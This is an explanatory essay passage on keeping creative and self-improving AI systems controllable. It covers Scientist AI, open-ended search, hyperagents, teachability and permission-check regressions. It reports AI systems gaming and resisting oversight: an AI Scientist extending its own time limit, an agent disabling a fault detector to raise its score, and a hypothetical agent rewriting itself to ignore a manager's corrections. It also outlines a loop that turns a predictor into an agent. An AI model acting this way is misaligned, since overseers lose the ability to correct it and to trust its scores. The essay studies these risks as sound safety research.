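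A system that only maximises information has no reason to prefer important questions. Suppose nobody knows whether carp first reached the lake in an odd or an even year, and a document in the town archive would settle it. Reading the document would gain a full bit, almost twice as much as the air pump, but it wouldn't help the fish. The pump scored highest in the calculation only because the biologist had already chosen the question.

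Inventing something useful requires a goal, but a person can supply it. Deutsch would object that choosing the problem is part of creativity, so by his standard Scientist AI would not be fully creative. This limitation matters little to people who already have plenty of unsolved problems to give it.

Krenn, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, wants to go further. In a co-written essay, he proposes turning curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives that a computer can calculate. A system with such objectives could find its own problems and might notice questions that no person would think to ask. But if designers rewarded it for surprising results from real experiments, it would have a preference about what happens in the world. It could then get such results by recommending a badly designed experiment or interfering with the equipment. Bengio and colleagues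 foresee such tampering and would exclude it from the experiments the system may consider.

In the 2026 paper, they give creative thought as an example of something that may require agency, and they would put any such agency in separate program code that people can read. This claim is weaker than saying that invention needs no agency, but it is easier to defend.

### Answers that change what they predict

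A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read the answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

A version of this problem can arise even with an honest predictor. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5 per cent, but if it publishes 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 95 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it publishes.

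One solution is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. Another is to ask what effect each possible answer would have and let people set a rule for choosing, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

These methods make a system less likely to use its answers to steer events, but they can't prevent an invention from having effects, because people want inventions for their effects. If the biologist follows bad advice about the lake, the fish die even though the system only answered her.

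### From a predictor to an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next question and repeat.

The program adds a goal and affordances to the predictor's intelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar loop as a risk in their design. They propose having the guardrail refuse dangerous questions, restricting access and regulating the technology by law. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

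Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could accept only factual questions and refuse to predict what an agent would do. This would stop a user from asking how an expert would make a drug, but it would not stop the program above, which only needs to ask what would happen if someone took a certain action. To stop that program, the system would have to recognise the harmful purpose behind a series of ordinary questions, which is much harder if the user spreads them over several accounts.

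Someone could also steal the predictor and run it without the guardrail. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. The weak form of the inseparability claim therefore holds for the predictor and its user together, but the strong form does not, because the predictor alone would have no tendency to act. Its designers would have to worry about people turning it into an agent, but not about it becoming one by itself.

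### The cost of waiting for people

Machines run experiments faster than people do. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that propose an experiment, run it in an automated laboratory, process the results and start again. The AI Scientist, the program that tried to extend its own time limit, does the same with experiments on computers.

Suppose a project needs 100 experiments, each of which takes an hour and depends on the one before. An automated laboratory could finish in just over four days. If a person had to approve each experiment the next morning, the project would take 100 working days. Approving ten at a time would cut this to ten working days, but the experiments in each batch could not build on one another, so the project might need more than 100.

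The delay matters much less when experiments are slow. Each test at the lake takes a summer, so a day's wait for approval makes little difference. The delay matters most in fields such as software and machine learning, where a computer can run an experiment in minutes.

Some research needs no new experiments. The research institute Ai2 built CodeScientist, which writes and runs its own experiments in code. Ai2 has also been exploring whether AI can form theories by reading scientific papers. Reading papers is cheaper and safer than running a laboratory, but they contain only what somebody has already measured.

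Bengio and colleagues would also let separate, readable code look things up or run tools for the predictor, as long as the results serve only as information and training never rewards the predictor for causing them. Similarly, an automated laboratory could carry out a fixed list of harmless procedures without asking anyone. That would recover much of the lost speed, but it would also give the whole system back some ability to act in the world. The 2026 safety case does not cover such a system.

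Competition makes the delay a bigger disadvantage. Infobae reports that Bengio sees most leading laboratories continuing to develop agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs. A company that waits for people to approve each experiment could lose a patent to one that doesn't, even if its ideas are just as good.

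## Can an open-ended search be steered while it runs?

People can approve experiments one at a time when each takes a summer. But some searches try thousands of candidates a day and build new ones from earlier ones, so people have to influence the search itself. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked how far people can do this in open-ended search, which keeps producing new artifacts without a fixed final goal. They saw a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in it.

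### What the designer wants and what the agents pursue

An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward a program for accuracy. In an open-ended search, the connection between the aim and the reward is much looser. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels and use biological evolution as their example:

| Level | Meaning | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants | Intelligent beings that do good |
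| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other desires |

Evolution has no designer, so the ideal objective here is a pretence for the sake of the comparison.

The levels can diverge in two places. First, rewarding survival produced organisms as different as human beings and tapeworms. Second, human desires no longer match what evolution rewards. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity kills more people than starvation does. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

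Ecoffet and colleagues think the second gap is partly a good thing. People can question their desires and pursue justice, art or knowledge instead of having as many children as possible. A search whose agents never departed from their incentives might lose much of what makes its results valuable. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't reassure a designer, because an agent that departs from its incentives could also choose something worse.

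The designer of an open-ended search controls it indirectly, by setting the incentives and the environment. The products emerge from these, often after a long chain of interactions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. A regulator who taxes sugar can expect companies to use less of it, but she can't predict which new products they will invent to avoid the tax.

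Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expects that making open-ended search safe will take much the same work as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning. He thinks the problems are of the same kind but harder in open-ended search. He is probably right about most of them, since reward hacking and misplaced desires occur in both. But the added difficulty matters if a designer who knows exactly what she wants can't work out which incentives would produce it.

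### Foxes and cane toads

The evidence from biology is mixed. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did nothing to reduce it and caused great ecological damage. An attempt to increase honey production also led to "killer bees".

The fox breeders stayed in control because they could inspect every generation and choose which animals would have offspring. Nobody could do that with the toads once they were loose. The comparison suggests that a search is easier to steer by repeated selection than by choosing good starting conditions and letting it run. It also suggests that the search's products should be contained until people know what they are like.

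Steering also depends on how predictable a search is. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution started again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence on this inconclusive, but computer scientists can run a small version of the experiment by stopping a search halfway, making ten copies and continuing each with different random choices. If all ten produce similar agents, the designer has some basis for predicting what an eleventh would produce.

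Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations. They said the evidence did not show whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved or whether trying to ensure good results from such complex systems is effectively hopeless.

### A minimum standard for every candidate

Novelty search is a common form of open-ended search. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from others, whether or not they are useful. Suppose each candidate is a program that drives a robot through a maze, and its behaviour is the place where the robot stops. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains, the novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

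ρ(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 metre from one earlier stopping place and 3 metres from another scores 2. The search breeds from the high scorers, so later robots reach new parts of the maze. Without walls, the search can wander indefinitely because there is always somewhere new to go.

A *minimal criterion* gives the search a boundary. Let f(x) measure some quality of the candidate and let m be the lowest acceptable value. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) uses this rule:

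score(x) = ρ(x) if f(x) is above m, and 0 otherwise

Only candidates that meet the standard can reproduce, and they compete only on novelty. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version in which the standard starts so low that every candidate passes, then rises as the population improves and never falls. This stops the search from spending most of its effort on behaviours that are new but useless.

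These searches used f to measure performance, but it could measure safety. A minimal criterion for safety would have an advantage over the penalties in the factory example, because no amount of novelty makes up for failing it, whereas a plan that earns an extra £20,000 is still profitable after a £5,000 penalty. The criterion only works if the safety measure detects the violation, though, and novelty search would reward a new way of evading detection because it is also a new behaviour.

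One experiment gives an idea of how much novelty is lost when a search has to meet a standard of quality. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) describes a search for new house designs that ran for 1,000 generations with different standards of quality.

| Minimum quality | Novel houses found, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 181 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 62 |

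Imposing a standard reduced the number of novel houses by about two-thirds, but doubling the standard reduced it very little further. Without a standard, the average quality of the population was only 0.033, so many of the lost houses were probably poor. These totals don't show how many good novel houses were lost, which a designer would want to know.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves a population of language models alongside a collection of tasks, and filters both with minimal criteria that test for usefulness but not harm. One filter removes models that write gibberish, since they might match a correct answer by luck. Another removes tasks that no current model can solve, which saves effort but may discard a problem that a later model could have solved.

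### Human taste and a substitute for it

People can choose the parents themselves, as the users of Karl Sims's program and Picbreeder did. They can also change the incentives during the search or stop a dangerous agent. Ecoffet and colleagues write that early experiments combining human selection with novelty search showed that people can make the search more efficient, and they suggest testing whether people can also make its products safer.

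Human attention is the main limit on steering. Someone who looks at twelve pictures at a time and spends ten seconds on each set needs about 23 hours to view 100,000 pictures. If the candidates are agents and judging each one's behavior takes ten minutes, the same number would take more than eight working years.

A model can learn to imitate human choices and then make most of them for people. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a large language model in place of human judgments of what is interesting. After a robot has learned to pick up a red cup, for example, the model should rank opening a door above picking up a blue cup, although both tasks are new. This addresses a weakness of novelty search, which can't distinguish trivial differences from important ones.

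Sheth and colleagues warn that these models may not reflect human values and may favour artifacts that are new but uninformative or misleading. The model's judgments of what is interesting could also narrow the search, much as preference training narrows a chatbot's answers. Designers would need a separate measure of harm, because interesting results can be dangerous. A chemist might find a new nerve agent fascinating, for example.

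### Filling some niches and leaving others empty

A minimal criterion rejects a bad candidate after the search has produced it. That may be too late if producing or testing the candidate causes the damage, as when a robot crashes into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a test they call *selective discovery*. The search receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches, and must find a strong candidate for every wanted niche without ever producing one for a forbidden niche.

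They suggest using MAP-Elites, which keeps the best design for each cell of a map, in a version that evolves pictures. Suppose the search wants a convincing picture of a lighthouse and must never produce a convincing rifle. It can breed from its pictures of candles or from its pictures of telescopes. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Parent | Chance that a child is a lighthouse | Chance that a child is a rifle |
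|---|---|---|
| Candle | 1% | 0.001% |
| Telescope | 4% | 0.1% |

If a is the chance of the wanted picture and b the chance of the forbidden one, the probability that the forbidden one appears first is

b / (a + b)

Breeding from pictures of telescopes takes 25 children on average to produce a picture of a lighthouse, with a 2.4 per cent risk that a rifle comes first. Starting from candles instead cuts that risk to 0.1 per cent but takes 100 children on average.

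Small risks add up if there are many wanted niches. With 50 niches and the same odds for each, the chance of producing at least one rifle is about 5 per cent by the safer route and 71 per cent by the faster one.

It is difficult to estimate b without producing rifles. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using the meanings of the niches. For example, a telescope is shaped more like a rifle than a candle is. This works for familiar objects but would work less well for new molecules, where a small change can turn a medicine into a poison. Some desired niches may also have no safe route to them, and the search would then have to leave them empty.

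Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it. It would be a particularly good test of whether a search can be both creative and controllable, because it counts the wanted inventions the search misses as well as the forbidden ones it produces.

### Safe neighbourhoods and small steps

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting exploration to a small distance around behaviour that people already know is safe, which can help a search avoid some bad candidates. They take the idea from reinforcement learning.

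Suppose a robot arm must never press on anything with more than 100 newtons of force. Engineers know that it presses with 40 newtons at a speed of 1, and that the force can't rise by more than 30 newtons for each extra unit of speed. They can therefore safely try any speed up to 3. If the force at speed 3 is only 70 newtons, they can go up to 4. The range of speeds known to be safe grows with each measurement, and the arm never has to try an unsafe one.

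This method cannot cross a dangerous gap. If the arm shakes violently between speeds 5 and 7 but runs smoothly at 8, the search will never find the better speed. Some radical inventions may lie beyond such gaps. Distance is also hard to define for many artifacts, since changing one character in a program can make it delete the wrong file. For these cases, Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate both novelty and risk.

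They also propose limiting how much an artifact may change from one version to the next, as William Latham's art program did. Such a limit gives overseers time to understand each version before the next one appears. But if each version of a program can change 5 per cent of its code, twenty steps can replace all of it. Designers could prevent this drift by also limiting the distance from the last version that people reviewed. With these limits, the search will miss any invention that works only when many parts change at once.

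### Which proposals have researchers tried?

Sheth and colleagues present their proposals as directions for research and test none of them. Many of the proposals borrow from methods others have used on systems with fixed tasks, so the evidence for them is uneven.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People steer the search | Picbreeder and similar systems, for art rather than safety |
| Minimal criteria | Several searches, for usefulness rather than safety |
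| Exploration near safe behaviour | Methods from reinforcement learning, where the task is fixed |
| Cheap monitors that refer doubtful cases to better ones | Work on supervising ordinary AI systems |
| Written principles that the system must follow | Training of ordinary language models |
| Alignment training that continues as the system changes | Methods for fixed tasks, without a way to cope with constant novelty |
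| Deliberate attempts to provoke failures | Tests of fixed models, not of a whole search as it develops |
| Budgets for change or complexity | A proposal without a cited trial |
| Overseers that evolve with the system | A proposal, similar to having varied agents check one another |
| Safety tests that change with the system | A proposal |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that people can steer an open-ended search at all. They don't show that people can keep the search safe, because people can recognise a picture they dislike more easily than a harmful program.

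### Systems that rewrite themselves

Steering is harder when a search can change its own way of searching. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but it uses a fixed routine to choose what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that edits the whole program, including itself. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system picks parents for new versions from an archive of earlier ones.

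The hyperagents improved at several kinds of work. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted scientific papers. The first version scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, but the best later versions were right 71 per cent of the time. Another task was to write rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents practised on rewards for walking and were then tested on rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Their rewards nearly always taught it to jump. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often taught it only to stand tall.

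They also got better at making improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the original editing part 50 rounds to build a program that grades mathematical proofs, and it typically scored zero. An editing part that had evolved on the earlier tasks scored 0.62. It had added useful tools, including a record of how each version performed and a memory for lessons from past mistakes.

The programs in these experiments ran in isolated containers without general internet access and with limits on time and memory. The researchers released the logs, kept the final test questions hidden and supervised the runs. They also barred the hyperagents from changing some parts of the system, including the code that scored them, the task data and the underlying language model. A hyperagent therefore had no permitted way to raise its score by editing the scorer, whereas a Darwin Gödel Machine agent had raised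 its score by disabling a fault detector.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents also couldn't change how the system chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues lifted this restriction in a separate experiment:

| How the system chose parents | Average score on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 |
| By a rule that hyperagents could rewrite, random at first | 0.491 |
| By a fixed rule that people designed | 0.532 |

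The differences could be due to chance, so there is no sign that this bound prevented any useful inventions. The result might be different for hyperagents that are better than people at designing search rules.

These experiments measured the hyperagents' task performance, not how often they tried to cross their bounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a system could still exploit weaknesses in the training score without changing the scoring code. They also say that such safeguards may become harder or even infeasible to maintain as self-improving systems become more capable.

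### Will it still accept corrections?

A system that changes how it learns might become harder to correct even if it never misbehaves in a test. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and learns from complaints. It rewrites its learning routine to ignore any complaint made by fewer than ten customers, which saves time and raises its score. When a manager later tells it that it has been misquoting the refund policy, it treats her correction as a single complaint and keeps making the mistake.

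Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safety has to include *teachability*. An agent is teachable if it can still take in new human information, such as a correction or a new rule, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself. They describe three ways an agent may stop being teachable: it may lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight, or start rejecting the changes that would make it easier to correct.

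Their remedy is to make each proposed change pass two gates:

1. The new version must perform at least as well as the old one.
2. The new version must still learn enough from a limited number of corrections.

For the second gate, engineers could give a copy of the email agent twenty corrections about an invented refund rule, then test it on new cases. The copy that ignores small numbers of complaints would fail. An agent that can edit the gates could remove one, so Wang and colleagues suggest enforcing them from outside the agent, as the hyperagent experiments did with scoring.

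The second gate would reject some improvements that make an agent less teachable. Wang and colleagues accept this tradeoff and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance. It could be worthwhile in a hospital but unnecessary in a program that designs board games.

The reasoning is sound, but their experiment adds little to it. They trained one version of a simple classifier for a limited time and another for longer, then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy before the corrections was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The corrections improved the first version by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44, but the spread in each result was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Neither version rewrote its own learning routine, so the experiment did not test the danger the argument is about.

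### Safety failures that survive improvement

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on a narrower problem. The researchers had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check whether an action is permitted. The edits were meant to make the programs more efficient or clearer, and the researchers recorded every unauthorised action.

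One kind of failure began with a sensible improvement. The original program checked with a permission service before every action. An edited version stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token had a new version number. This version made fewer checks and passed every test. Then the researchers changed the service so that one user's permission could depend on another's. If Ana lends Ben access to a file and later loses her own, Ben should lose his too. But his token keeps the same version number, so the edited program still opens the file for him.

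The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four generations in 72 runs, 24 with each of three language models. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often refused permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they still asked every time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then varied which programs had to pass up-to-date tests: the *parent* (the program the language model edits next), the program in *use*, or both.

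| Tests for the parent | Tests for the program in use | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Unsafe in new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Up to date | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | Up to date | 0 | 2 |
| Up to date | Up to date | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the difference came from checking the program in use. This helps invention, because a search can keep an unsafe program as a source of ideas without putting it into use. It assumes that testing the program is harmless, as it was in this simulation.

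An archive can make the problem worse if its scores are out of date. In another 48 runs, the researchers used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar program, OpenEvolve. In 22 of them, the system kept using an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one, because it relied on scores from before the change. When the researchers updated the scores, every run ended with a program that passed the original tests. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 with the old scores.

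A system also needs a rule for when every candidate fails. Many systems keep the current program. In tests that started from 42 programs that had already failed, GPT-5.6 Sol's first proposals all failed in 6 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's all failed in 8. Keeping the current program left all of these cases unsafe, while going back to the original program made them all safe. If no available program passes, the system can pause.

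A repair may also work better if it starts from an older version. When three other models did the editing, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe after six generations of revising the failed versions, compared with only one when the models revised the originals. The advantage varied between models.

These precautions still allowed useful improvement. In the main study, fully testing each program, or going back to an earlier one that passed the current tests, left every final program correct. On average, the final programs used over 43 per cent fewer resources to run than the originals, not counting testing. A program that people use only a few times might not save enough to make up for the resources used in testing it.

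Saving money on permission checks is a modest invention, and the permission rules were clear enough for a computer to test. The language models that wrote the edits stayed the same throughout. A hyperagent can also rewrite the part of itself that makes the edits, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same precautions would work when that part changes along with the programs.
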